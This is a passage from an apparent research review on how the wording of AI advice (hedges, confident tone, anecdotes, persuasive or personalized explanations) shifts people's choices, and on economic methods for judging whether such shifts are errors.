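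The hedges improved accuracy even though they were unrelated to correctness, probably because they prompted people to check. In the first-person group, participants reported using their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues attributed the gain in accuracy to less reliance on wrong answers. The gain also depended on the AI being a poor adviser, since it was right only half the time and people did better without it. A random hedge can't help in this way when there is nothing to look up.

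The hedge replaced the "Yes" or "No" at the start of the answer, which complicates the match because the hedged version also lacked a one-word verdict. The hedges also seem to have affected accuracy on questions whose answers had none. The first-person group scored 75.7% on hedged questions and 73.6% on unhedged ones, both roughly ten points above the group that never saw a hedge. Comparing hedged with unhedged questions within the first-person group would therefore miss most of the gain in accuracy.

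### Confident explanations and unreported errors

An AI can also sound confident or hesitant in the reasoning behind its answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 American crowdworkers a picture and a short description of a social situation, along with one explanation that reasoned step by step to a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers either left the reasoning intact or introduced an error (a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail).

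They also randomized the tone, independently of the errors, by substituting words. Hedged versions used words like "might" and "perhaps", neutral ones used "likely" and "suggests", and confident ones used "definitely" and "it is evident that".

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement with verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
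| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording suppresses scrutiny and leaves agreement and trust largely unchanged. The evidence on scrutiny is weaker than it looks, because the percentages for each tone seem to combine flawed and sound explanations. Across all tones, participants reported errors in 15.5% of sound explanations and an average of about 58% of flawed ones, and the second figure is higher than the rate for any tone in the table. Part of the ten-point drop could therefore be a fall in false alarms, which would be an improvement. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since it was largest for explanations with a missing step.

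The finding on trust has a different weakness. The reported margins imply a 90% interval of about −0.08 to 0.36 points for the difference in trust between confident and hedged wording, so an equivalence test would pass only with an equivalence margin above about 0.36 points.

The researchers checked that the versions were similar in length (differing by 1.5 tokens, or word fragments, on average) and contained the intended hedges and markers of certainty. Neither check shows that the claims stayed the same. "The man might be stealing" and "the man is definitely stealing" are about equally long, but only the second rules out his innocence. This change in meaning makes the result, if anything, more striking. A confident claim about something unclear in a picture is itself an error, so careful readers should have reported more errors under confident wording.

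### Hedges that point to mistakes

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to find it among 24 similar ones. The AI had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time. Its moves were judged by 210 adults in the United Kingdom, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, rather than by the original players. They read the recorded conversations and said what they would do next, but their answers had no effect on the puzzle.

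Three of the five groups saw a precise description of the piece the AI had picked. One of them saw no hedges. For another, the researchers used the answer key to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves. For the third, they added the same hedges wherever the AI's estimate of its own uncertainty passed a threshold.

| Moves that received a hedge | Accepted without the hedge | Accepted with the hedge |
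|---|---|---|
| Wrong moves, chosen from the answer key | 59% | 34% |
| Wrong moves, chosen by the AI's uncertainty | 57% | 41% |
| Right moves, chosen by the AI's uncertainty | 87% | 49% |

The fall in acceptance of wrong moves from 59% to 34% was statistically significant, and acceptance of right moves barely changed in that group. When the hedges were placed according to the AI's own uncertainty, acceptance of wrong moves did not fall significantly. Acceptance of right moves fell more, but that result is based on only 13 moves, and the paper reports no significance test for it.

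The hedges based on the answer key were much more informative than the AI's own. Every answer-key hedge marked a wrong move, so a judge who knew this would have accepted none of those moves. The AI hedged 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of its hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. A judge who knew this should hardly have reacted to the AI's hedges. The judges didn't know how either set of hedges was placed, and they trusted moves with answer-key hedges too much and moves with the AI's own hedges too little.

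The 59% to 34% result therefore shows that people can use a good warning, but it isn't evidence that tone biases them. An AI in use couldn't apply the same method because it has no answer key. The group that saw the AI's own hedges came closer to a matched trial, because those hedges were almost unrelated to correctness.

Plain content mattered about as much as the warnings. Adding the precise description to the AI's original, often vague message cut acceptance of wrong moves from 78% to 57%, and adding the answer-key hedges cut it further to 36%. (Poelitz and colleagues describe the hedges in the 2024 medical experiment as having failed to improve accuracy, but Kim and colleagues report a gain of nine points for the first-person version.)

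### From words to probabilities

Researchers have to measure how much confidence a phrase conveys, and one method is to have people rate many phrases. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), a language model wrote 50 versions of an answer at five levels of confidence, and people then annotated them. The prompt called for the same core answer at every level, but the lowest level was a refusal to answer. A set of matched variants would have to leave that level out because a refusal doesn't convey the core answer.

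Another method is to record what people do. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues measured how often people relied on answers with different openings.

| Opening | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

These percentages measure reliance rather than perceived probability. Someone may think an answer is 60% likely to be right and still decline to rely on it, so the figures also depend on how cautious people are. Small differences, such as the one between "I am sure it's" (84%) and "I'm sure it's" (88%), mean little because all the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase.

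Readers infer different probabilities from the same wording. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite research showing that experts and the public interpret probability words differently. Context also matters, since "probably safe" may sound more worrying about a bridge than about a hiking trail. Some readers may take "I think" as politeness and others as real doubt.

Yeh and colleagues therefore describe each expression by a spread of perceived probabilities, using a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The average is α/(α + β), and a larger sum α + β means that readers agree more closely. Two phrases with the same average can lead to very different choices. Suppose readers' interpretations of one phrase have a distribution with α = 20 and β = 10, and those of another have one with α = 2 and β = 1. Both average 67%, but if people follow advice only when they think it is more than 75% likely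 to be right, about 17% of readers follow advice worded the first way and 44% follow advice worded the second way.

Yeh and colleagues built a dictionary of hedging expressions on this principle, but its ratings came from language models. The dictionary could help a researcher choose phrases for a pilot, though human readers would have to confirm what the phrases convey.

### Whether confident wording exploits a bias or misuses a valid cue

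If people in a trial follow confident advice more often even though tone is unrelated to correctness, one interpretation is that the adviser has misused a valid cue. Relying on confidence works whenever speakers know roughly how much they know, and people can't be expected to guess that a researcher has broken the link between confidence and correctness. On this view, the adviser is at fault, and the people who followed the advice haven't reasoned badly. An experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), which Poelitz and colleagues cite, supports this view. Stated confidence influenced whether people believed a model's predictions, but the model's observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted them.

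Nobody has time to verify everything, so it can also be sensible to spend more time checking answers that sound doubtful than answers that sound confident. This could explain why participants in Park and colleagues' experiment reported fewer errors in confident explanations.

The case for bias is that people learned how to interpret confident wording from other people, and the same rule may not suit a chatbot. Users have also had plenty of opportunity to notice this. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research that found language models' expressions of confidence and doubt to be poorly calibrated. In the moral scenarios, participants could also see the picture, the description and the reasoning, which were better evidence than tone. If the word "clearly" makes people overlook a contradiction between two steps, they are relying on weaker evidence when they have stronger evidence.

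How valid the cue is depends partly on whether a model uses hedges consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They estimated a model's confidence in a statement by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the new answers that didn't contradict the statement. They averaged this confidence for each hedging phrase and used the average to predict the model's confidence in new statements containing that phrase. The typical error was 8 to 16 percentage points within a dataset and 12 to 29 when the new statements came from a different dataset.

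Models ranked phrases fairly consistently across datasets, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For the model Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out statements without a hedge. A reader may therefore learn more from whether a model hedges than from whether it says "probably" or "possibly". Consistent rankings also don't show that a model is accurate, because it can give the same wrong answer every time.

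Telling participants that the tone was chosen at random, as in the notice described earlier for other wordings, could help separate the two interpretations, as could giving them feedback on practice questions. None of the three experiments did either, so their results fit both interpretations.

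## Anecdotes, narratives and conversational style

An anecdote is harder to information-match than a hedge because it adds a case to the evidence. Suppose an AI adviser gives the complication rate for an operation and then describes a patient who had a complication. Readers of that version know about one more bad outcome than readers who saw only the rate, so they should raise their estimate of the risk a little. A researcher who simply compared the two versions would mistake this increase for bias.

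A writer can keep a story from adding evidence by taking it from a case that the statistic already includes. If the story has to be new, a researcher can calculate how far one more case should move a careful reader, and check whether participants move further than that.

### Stories about cases already counted

In this pair, the story adds no patient to the count:

> Of the last 200 patients who had this operation here, 20 had a complication, usually an infection that meant an extra week in hospital. I'd have the operation.

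> Of the last 200 patients who had this operation here, 20 had a complication, usually an infection that meant an extra week in hospital. One of the 20 was a teacher who missed her daughter's wedding. I'd have the operation.

Both versions describe the infection, because readers often learn from a story how bad an outcome is, as well as that it happened. Someone who had imagined a day of soreness would have good reason to reconsider after learning about the extra week in hospital. The wedding is harder to classify, because everyone knows that a week in hospital can ruin plans, but some readers may not have thought of it. A belief check should therefore ask how bad a complication would be as well as how likely it is.

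The second version is also longer and livelier, so a third version could tell an equally long story about one of the other 180 patients, a teacher who went home on time and danced at the wedding. The two stories would then differ mainly in which patient the adviser picked. Readers might still infer that an adviser who picks a bad outcome wants to warn them. Telling readers that the story was chosen at random would weaken that inference.

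### What one new case is worth

Suppose a reader starts with a *uniform prior*, which treats every complication rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After hearing of s complications in n patients, the reader's estimate of the risk to the next patient should be

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

With 20 complications in 200 patients, the estimated risk is 21/202, or 10.4%. One further complication raises it to 22/203, or 10.8%. If readers of the story put the risk at 18% on average, the new case justifies less than half a percentage point of the difference. They would need to hear of 19 further complications in a row to justify an estimate of 18%.

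The same story is worth far more to someone who has little else to go on.

| What the reader already knows | Estimated risk | After one further complication | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 2 complications in 20 patients | 13.6% | 17.4% | 3.8 |
| 20 in 200 | 10.4% | 10.8% | 0.4 |
| 200 in 2,000 | 10.04% | 10.08% | 0.04 |

The calculation assumes that the new patient is as relevant as each of the others. If the 200 operations were at a distant hospital and the new one was at the reader's own, the reader might reasonably count the 200 as only 20 local patients, and 3.8 points would be a fairer limit. Stating that all the cases come from the same place and period prevents this problem. The calculation also assumes that the adviser came across the case by chance. An adviser who looks for a complication can find one whatever the rate is, so a case chosen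 that way deserves even less weight.

The limit on how much the new case can change beliefs also limits how much it can change choices, which can be calculated with the same sensitivity analysis used for other beliefs. If each extra point of perceived risk lowers acceptance of the operation by 1.5 points, the new case can explain at most about 0.7 points of any gap in acceptance.

### Vivid messages, and stories against statistics

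The evidence on whether pictures, concrete details and personal stories persuade better than abstract prose has been mixed for decades. Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory studies in 1982 and called the effect of vividness "weak if existent at all". Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, agreed that the effect was often absent, but noted that vividness sometimes made attitudes more favourable and sometimes less. They proposed that vivid material brings more associations to mind, which helps a message only if the associations are favourable.

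Blondé and Girandola (2016) reached a more positive conclusion in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*. They pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found that vivid messages shifted attitudes by an average of 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39. Without outliers, the averages fell to 0.17 and 0.22. Even these may be too high, because the meta-analysis left out experiments that reported a non-significant result without the figures needed to calculate an effect. Results also varied widely. In a 1993 experiment by Frey and Eagly, a vivid message lowered agreement by 0.46 standard deviations, perhaps because the details distracted people from the argument.

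None of these averages estimates the effect of an information-matched anecdote. The meta-analysis included any manipulation of vividness, such as replacing a scientific diagram with a photograph or statistics with personal accounts. The largest effect, 2.22 standard deviations, came from a comparison of narrative and statistical evidence in which the two groups read different evidence.

Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, compared anecdotal with statistical evidence across 61 papers. Anecdotes were more persuasive when emotional engagement was high, as with a severe threat, a health issue or a decision that affected the reader personally, and statistics were more persuasive when it was low. A story should therefore have more influence on someone choosing an operation than on someone comparing savings accounts for a relative. But the meta-analysis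 doesn't show that people gave either kind of evidence more weight than it deserved.

An earlier working paper by three of the same researchers comes closer to a test of bias. In *Involved but Inaccurate*, Freling, Saini and Yang (2014) asked 293 people to choose between two car insurance policies for a long stay abroad. Customer satisfaction ratings favoured one policy, and a colleague's experience favoured the other. The researchers varied how involved people were in the decision. Greater involvement made people rely less on the colleague's story, but involvement that came from feeling vulnerable made them rely on it more. This extra reliance is hard to defend, because being more likely to need the insurance makes the choice more important without making one colleague's story better evidence.

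A story's influence may also grow with time. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2023), in *Stories, statistics, and memory*, document that stories come to mind more easily than statistics. Blondé and Girandola describe an experiment in which vividness affected judgments only after a delay. A trial that records choices only minutes after the advice could miss much of an anecdote's influence, so it is worth asking participants again a week later.

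### Explanations written to persuade

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested narratives in the looser sense of explanations in ordinary prose. Their 320 participants read a table of facts about a person and an AI's prediction, then made their own prediction. Half predicted whether students would pass a course, and half whether people earned more than $108,000 a year. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they were right.

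A quarter of the participants saw only the AI's prediction. The rest also saw an explanation by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked to write in a plain style, a persuasive style, or a "propaganda and logical fallacies style". Changing this instruction changed the prediction for 2 of 58 people in the income data and 3 of 58 students. The researchers dropped those cases, so all versions recommended the same answer in each remaining case.

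Participants followed the AI at significantly different rates across the four conditions (p = 0.03), but their accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.44). They followed it more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase was smaller and not significant with the persuasive style, and smaller still with the propaganda style. The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and reduce accuracy, but the results support neither prediction.

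An exploratory analysis suggests why accuracy stayed flat. Explanations made people follow wrong predictions more often, by at least as much as right ones. The AI was right about 70% of the time, so if people followed both right and wrong predictions 5 points more often, accuracy would rise by only

0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points.

A trial with 80 people per condition could easily miss a gain of that size. It could also miss a small loss, which would occur if reliance on wrong predictions rose more than 7/3 times as much as reliance on right ones.

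The only significant difference in reliance was between two conditions that differ in content, because an explanation gives people information that a bare prediction doesn't. The rationale in the pension experiment raised the same problem. The three styles of explanation come closer to matched variants, and Marusich and colleagues found that they were similar in average length and reading level. But the sample texts for one student differ in content. Both of the student's parents finished high school but went no further. The neutral explanation doesn't mention this, the persuasive one presents it as a handicap, and the propaganda version presents it as a sign that the family values education. Five to ten hours of study a week is "reasonable" in the neutral version and "modest" in the propaganda version.

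Participants could check the facts in the table, but they had to judge how much each fact should count. The three explanations made different arguments about this, so they differed in more than tone. The feedback after every case probably also weakened any effect of style, since participants could use it to learn how much to trust the AI.

### Advice tied to the reader's life

The stock-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues controlled its content more tightly. It crossed two kinds of personalization, with 60 investors in each of the four groups. For *style personalization*, the AI adapted its tone, punctuation, hedging and reply length to the participant's personality scores. Without it, the AI wrote plain sentences in a flat tone. For *context personalization*, the AI tied every reply to at least one fact about the participant's life, such as their job, age or income. All four groups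 had the same evidence, script and method of assigning the AI's ranking.

| Average outcome | Context absent | Context present | Style absent | Style present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% | 40.8% | 53.3% |
| Movement toward the AI's ranking (at most 4) | 0.98 | 1.48 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| Shift in likelihood of investing toward the AI's ranking | 27.4 | 27.6 | 29.2 | 25.8 |
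| Rise in confidence (out of 100) | 8.4 | 5.8 | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| Felt influenced (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.20 | 4.79 | 4.86 |
| Thought the AI's ranking was right (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.42 | 5.46 | 5.35 |
| Trusted the AI's performance (0–7) | 5.25 | 5.41 | 5.32 | 5.33 |

After correction for multiple tests, the only significant effects were those of context personalization on the rankings and on how influenced people felt.

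The third row doesn't fit easily with the first two. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to invest in each stock. The shift is the change in that rating for the AI's top choice minus the change for its bottom choice. It was about 27 points both with and without context personalization, and the difference between the two conditions has a margin of error of about 10 points. Perhaps personalization mostly swapped stocks with nearly equal ratings, which changes the ranking but hardly changes the ratings. The claim that personalization steered people's decisions therefore depends on the rankings.

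Some of the extra changes also didn't bring people closer to the AI's ranking. With context personalization, total movement in people's rankings, in any direction, rose by 0.70, but movement toward the AI's rose by only 0.50. That could happen if hearing about their own circumstances made some people rethink what they wanted from an investment.

Rahman and colleagues say that context personalization added no new evidence. Their check of the transcripts covered evidence about the companies, and for that evidence the statement is true. But the AI's instructions also changed the emphasis. The participant's job and strongest personal value set the leading criterion, income and household set the stakes, and age and location set the time horizon. If the AI tells a 63-year-old that a company's new drugs may take fifteen years to pay off, it is making a claim about whether the stock suits that person.

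The researchers had assigned the AI's ranking in advance, so the AI could have used the same person's age to argue for any of the three companies. Someone who knew this should have been suspicious of arguments about fit, though an argument can be sound even if a researcher decided in advance that the AI would make it.

Two more groups could help show whether the rankings changed because of information about fit or because the AI addressed participants personally. In one group, the AI would mention personal facts irrelevant to the choice, such as the participant's home town. In the other, it would give the relevant considerations impersonally ("someone who needs the money within five years might prefer A"). If mentioning the home town changed rankings as much as mentioning age and income did, information about fit would be a poor explanation. If the impersonal version changed rankings as much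 as the personal one, addressing participants personally would matter little.

The paper's conclusion that style personalization had no downstream effects is too strong. The share of people who changed their ranking was 12.5 percentage points higher with it, a difference that was significant before correction (p = 0.044) but not after. Style personalization was also much harder to notice. It raised participants' ratings of how well the AI matched their style by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, whereas context personalization raised the equivalent rating by 2.2. Because the comparison was with a flat tone, any effect could have come from livelier writing or different hedging. Testing whether the match itself matters would require a group that got a style meant for someone else.

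### Liking the adviser and following the advice

Context personalization changed rankings without significantly changing people's opinions of the AI, including how correct, intelligent, likeable or trustworthy they found it. In equivalence tests, six of the seven differences fell within 0.4 standard deviations. The exception was likeability, which was slightly lower with personalization. However, Rahman and colleagues chose the 0.4 margin after collecting the data. The margin is also wide, since they treat an effect of 0.41 standard deviations on how influenced people felt as a real change.

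Other studies found the opposite pattern. Blondé and Girandola describe experiments from 1988 in which people judged vivid messages more persuasive than plain ones, but the vivid messages didn't change their attitudes any more. Rahman and colleagues cite Ruijten's finding that matching a system's style to the user's personality improved opinions of the system without making it more persuasive, while a dominant style was more persuasive but less liked. In the financial-advice study described earlier, planner-style advice earned more trust, but participants didn't make any financial decisions, so the study couldn't test whether style would affect them.

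In the stock experiment, investors who described themselves as advanced or expert had more moral trust in the AI than less experienced investors (5.46 against 4.75 out of 7), but felt less influenced by it. They also changed their rankings less often (38.6% against 52.0%), though that difference was not significant after correction.

People who began furthest from the AI's ranking moved furthest toward it, even though they were less inclined to think it was right. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that skepticism doesn't protect people from influence. A simpler explanation is that these people had more room to move. Wherever they started, people moved about the same share of the distance available to them. The paper also cites Eder and colleagues, who found that people rated models sharing their opinions as the most persuasive but changed their minds least after talking to them. This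 may be for the same reason, since someone who already agrees with an adviser can't move any closer.

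## What a difference shows when no right answer is known

Suppose an AI compares two pension funds, A and B, and a trial presents the same sentences in two orders. When A comes first, 62% of people choose it, compared with 50% when B comes first. Nobody knows which fund suits which person, but under a few assumptions the 12-point gap still gives a minimum for how many people chose badly.

### A lower bound on error

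At least 12% of people would choose a different fund depending on which version they saw, because people who would choose the same fund either way add equally to both percentages. If one fund is better for each of these switchers by that person's own standard, each switcher picks the worse fund under exactly one of the two versions. When people are equally likely to see either version, switchers choose the worse fund half the time on average, so at least 6% of all choices are mistakes.

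This argument requires matched information. If readers could validly infer from the order which fund the adviser favoured, a switcher might be choosing sensibly both times. The argument also requires settled preferences, so that the same fund is better for a person whichever version they read. It also assumes that nobody is indifferent, because someone who likes both funds equally can take either without making a mistake. If 5% of people switch because they are indifferent, as few as 7% may switch despite having a better option, and the bound falls to 3.5%.

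The bound is also lower when the versions are assigned unequally. If three quarters of people see fund A first, it is only 3%, since all the switchers might choose wrongly only when they see the rarer version. The gap is also an estimate, and with 500 people per version, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 18 points. A cautious researcher would therefore claim only that at least about 3% of choices are mistakes.

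The true error rate could be far higher, because people who choose the same fund under both versions may be wrong both times.

### Which version misleads people

The gap doesn't show which version causes the mistakes. Every row below fits the same trial result, though the assumed share of people for whom fund A is better differs from row to row.

| A is better for | Fewest possible errors with A first | Fewest possible errors with B first | Average |
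|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 0% | 6% |
| 56% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 62% | 0% | 12% | 6% |
| 80% | 18% | 30% | 24% |

A gap of zero doesn't rule out mistakes either, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. If 20% of people choose whichever fund comes first and another 20% choose whichever comes second, the two versions produce identical totals, but 20% of choices are mistakes. *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (2025) notes that framing affects people differently, while aggregate data pool their choices.

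Splitting the sample can reveal some of these opposite movements. Say half the participants are novices and half are experts. If the order makes novices 20 percentage points more likely to choose the first fund and experts 20 points less likely, the overall gap is zero, but at least 20% of participants are switchers. The researcher should choose the groups in advance, because some groups will differ by chance.

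### Leaving the conflict open

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) judge welfare from choices without assuming that a hidden preference lies behind them. They define an *ancillary condition* as a feature, such as a default or an anchor, that may affect a choice but shouldn't affect anyone's assessment of which option is better for the person. Roughly, one option is better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. By this criterion, someone who picks fund A in both orders is better off with A, but neither fund ranks above the other for someone who switches. The 6% bound then disappears, because the criterion never ranks the option a person chose below the one they rejected.

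Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to exclude choices that people make while misperceiving their options. Such a choice is a mistake if it conflicts with what the person chooses when they perceive their options correctly. For example, some American visitors to the UK step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right, and this isn't evidence that they want to be hit.

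In a trial of advice, a belief check can justify excluding some choices. For example, a researcher has good reason to disregard choices that people made after wrongly adding up the cumulative deaths in the lung cancer figures.

Bernheim and Rangel argue that asking people which of their own choices should count doesn't settle the matter, because the answer is just another choice made under particular conditions. It could conflict with a further choice about which answer to trust, and so on without end. They are also wary of following the most common choice, because researchers can invent any number of versions of a choice that favour one option, and a rare version may be the only one people understand.

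### People whom the order doesn't move

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, get more out of the data by focusing on *consistent choosers*, who would make the same choice under both versions. They assume that these people choose what they prefer. Suppose also that nobody moves against the push, so nobody chooses fund A only when B comes first. The trial then divides people into three groups:

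- The 50% who choose A when B comes first would choose A either way.
- The 38% who choose B when A comes first would choose B either way.
- The remaining 12% are switchers.

The share of consistent choosers who prefer A is

50 / (50 + 38) = 57%.

The calculation works even though each person sees only one version and nobody can identify the individual switchers. It fails if another bias affects both versions. For example, if both versions exaggerate A's past returns, people may consistently choose A by mistake.

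If some people do move against the push, 57% is a minimum. These *defiers* are counted as consistent choosers of A under one version and of B under the other, so they add equally to both groups and move the estimate toward 50%. If 20% of people were defiers, the true groups would be 30% and 18%, and 62.5% of consistent choosers would prefer A.

Defiers matter even more for conclusions about everyone. Without them, between 50% and 62% of people prefer A, depending on what the switchers prefer. If the trial can't rule out defiers, the range is 12% to 100%. At the bottom of that range, only 12% choose A consistently, and everyone else is a switcher who prefers B. So up to 88% of people could prefer B even though A gets at least half of the choices in each order.

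A reversed gap in any subgroup, if too large to be chance, would show that defiers exist, but not finding one wouldn't rule them out. Assuming there are no defiers seems reasonable when the trigger is a ticked box, but it is riskier when the trigger is a very confident tone, which might put some people off.

### Extending the result to switchers

The 57% figure applies to the whole population only if switchers prefer A as often as consistent choosers do. They may not, because people with more at stake are probably harder to sway. If those who prefer A care a lot and those who prefer B care little, most of the switchers will prefer B.

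One remedy is to assume that switchers have the same preferences as consistent choosers of similar age, income and so on. Another is to vary how easily people are swayed, such as by giving a random half more time. Suppose the shares choosing A under the two variants are 62% and 50% without extra time, and 58% and 54% with it. If there are no defiers, extra time raises consistent choosers of A from 50% to 54% of people, and consistent choosers of B from 38% to 42%. So half of the people made consistent by extra time prefer A. This assumes that extra time makes nobody easier to sway and doesn't change which fund anyone prefers.

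Goldin and Reck tried their approach on 9,887 employees of an American company that began enrolling new staff in its pension plan by default in 1998. Participation was 49.1% among people hired before the change and 85.9% among those hired after it. If the default never led anyone to choose the opposite option, 63.2% of employees would have made the same choice under either default, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol. The estimate for all employees depends on further assumptions.

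| Assumption | Employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| Some people may move against the default | At least 35.0% |
| Nobody moves against the default | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| Also, switchers have the same preferences as consistent employees | 77.7% |
| Also, this holds only among people of the same pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
| Instead, within such groups, people switch when they have little at stake | 69.2% |

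The 77.7% figure is probably too high, because demographic groups less sensitive to the default also tended to have a stronger preference for enrolling. The estimates in the last two rows allow for this in different ways and still indicate that most employees preferred to enrol.

The analysis also requires that employees didn't read the default as advice. Goldin and Reck point out that employees whom the company hadn't enrolled automatically didn't move their contributions to the default rate, which they might have done if they had seen it as a recommendation. Participants in a trial of AI advice know they are reading advice, so the trial can't use this argument and has to rely on belief checks.

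### Choosing a benchmark

A researcher can say which version misled people only if their choices under some condition count as correct. A neutral variant can show which version changed people's choices, but not whether the change was for the worse, because removing a trigger doesn't guarantee that people choose well. For defaults and order effects, Goldin and Reck see little reason to believe that any observed version leads everyone to their preferred option. In the fund example, a neutral version is also hard to write, because one fund has to come first.

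Showing both versions side by side makes it obvious that the order is arbitrary, but it also draws attention to what the researcher is testing. Someone must still decide which version goes on the left, and Goldin and Reck note that the order in which people see two frames can affect their behaviour.

Another possible standard is what people would choose after reflection. Advocates of nudges often appeal to the decisions people would make with full attention, complete information and complete self-control. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a field experiment that shows how hard this standard is to apply. Workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon than if they chose after lunch, whatever the delivery time. Workers who reflected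 on their choices might also reach different conclusions at different times of day.

Later outcomes can help when they are relevant to what people wanted. In the pension study, employees had to stay at the company for two years to keep the employer's contributions. The demographic groups with the strongest estimated preference for enrolling were also the most likely to stay that long, which suggests that the estimates reflected sensible expectations and not just bias.

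However, using outcomes as the benchmark in a matched trial can require a much larger sample. Suppose fund A leaves switchers $1,000 better off on average than fund B. If there are no defiers, the two arms differ by only $120 on average, because the order changed 12% of choices. Detecting that difference takes about 69 times as many people as detecting a difference of $1,000.

### When no preference existed beforehand

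The lower bound on error also assumes that switchers already had a preference that the advice could distort. Some people may form one only while deciding. Infante and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. Students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who first received the mug and then considered selling it valued it at $7.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

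Infante and colleagues argue that treating such inconsistencies as mistakes implicitly assumes that each person has an inner rational agent, and that psychology distorts this agent's preferences. Economists who rely on this assumption don't explain how the agent thinks. If it doesn't exist, a switcher may have no better fund by their own standard, in which case neither version leads them into error. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same quantity of energy. But the right answer is known in that case, so nobody needs matched variants to find the mistake.

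Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, accepts much of this objection but still thinks people can make mistakes. He thinks people probably weigh the different aspects of their experience only when something requires it, such as a choice, but they can still misunderstand what an option will give them. In his example, a woman who prefers apples to pears picks a yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas. It actually contains pears, and the red box contains apples, so she has chosen the wrong box by her own taste. A saver who picks fund A because they misread its fees has also made a mistake, even if they had never thought about pensions before.

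This definition avoids the circularity of defining mistakes as choices that conflict with true preferences, and true preferences as whatever people choose when they aren't mistaken. When someone's choices conflict but they have misunderstood nothing, Bernheim leaves the conflict unresolved. If their valuation of an object varies between $3 and $5 across conditions without misunderstanding, owning it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to them. On his view, a researcher who finds a gap between matched variants also needs evidence that readers misunderstood something before concluding that they made an error.

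*The Synthesis of Preference* takes a middle position, that people have lasting dispositions but also construct some preferences on the spot. A saver might have a settled dislike of large losses but no view on these two funds. If only a third of the 12% had a settled preference between the funds, the bound on mistakes would fall from 6% to 2%. Goldin and Reck note that someone who thinks the preferences of switchers don't count at all can use only the 57% for consistent choosers.

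Even if the objection is right, the gap shows that at least 12% of people drew different information from the two versions, didn't mind which fund they got, had no settled preference, or would have chosen the worse fund under one version. The trial can't show how many people belong in each category.

### Influence, error, harm and manipulation

A matched trial directly measures *influence*, the change in choices that a version causes. Influence doesn't always produce *error*, which is choosing the worse option by one's own standard. Suppose putting fund B first changes 12% of choices. If everyone who switches to B prefers it by their own standard, every change is an improvement.

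*Harm* also depends on how much people lose. A 6% error rate costs an average of 60 cents per person if the wrong fund costs a switcher $10, but $600 if it costs $10,000. Choices at a single price don't reveal these amounts. Goldin and Reck show that measuring them requires variation in price and further assumptions about how preferences relate to susceptibility. A researcher could randomly vary fund A's fee and see how high it has to be before people abandon A under each version.

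*Manipulation* is an accusation about how an adviser treats people. Philosophers disagree about its definition, but they usually consider what the adviser intended or whether the influence bypassed the person's judgment. A trial can't measure the adviser's intention, because a random number generator picks the version. Outside the trial, an adviser might put fund A first to earn a commission or because A comes first in the alphabet, and the effect on choices could be the same 12 points either way.

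## What the trials show about AI advice in real use

A matched trial measures how far a bias trigger moves the people who see it. The trigger's influence in a product also depends on how often the product uses it. Suppose an AI preselects fund A in 15% of its replies about pensions, and preselection raises A's share of choices by 6 percentage points. If each person reads one reply and then decides, the average shift is

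0.15 × 6 = 0.9 points.

A trigger that moved people by only 1 point but appeared in every reply would have slightly more influence overall.

The calculation requires exposure to be independent of susceptibility, so people who see the trigger must be no easier to sway than everyone else. The trigger must also push in one direction. If the AI preselected A and B equally often, the average shift would be zero, although the preselection would still change some people's choices.

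### Why multiplying can give the wrong answer

People often exchange several messages with an AI before they decide. If each of five replies independently has a 15% chance of containing the trigger, 56% of people see it at least once. The average shift depends on how the effects of repeated exposures combine.

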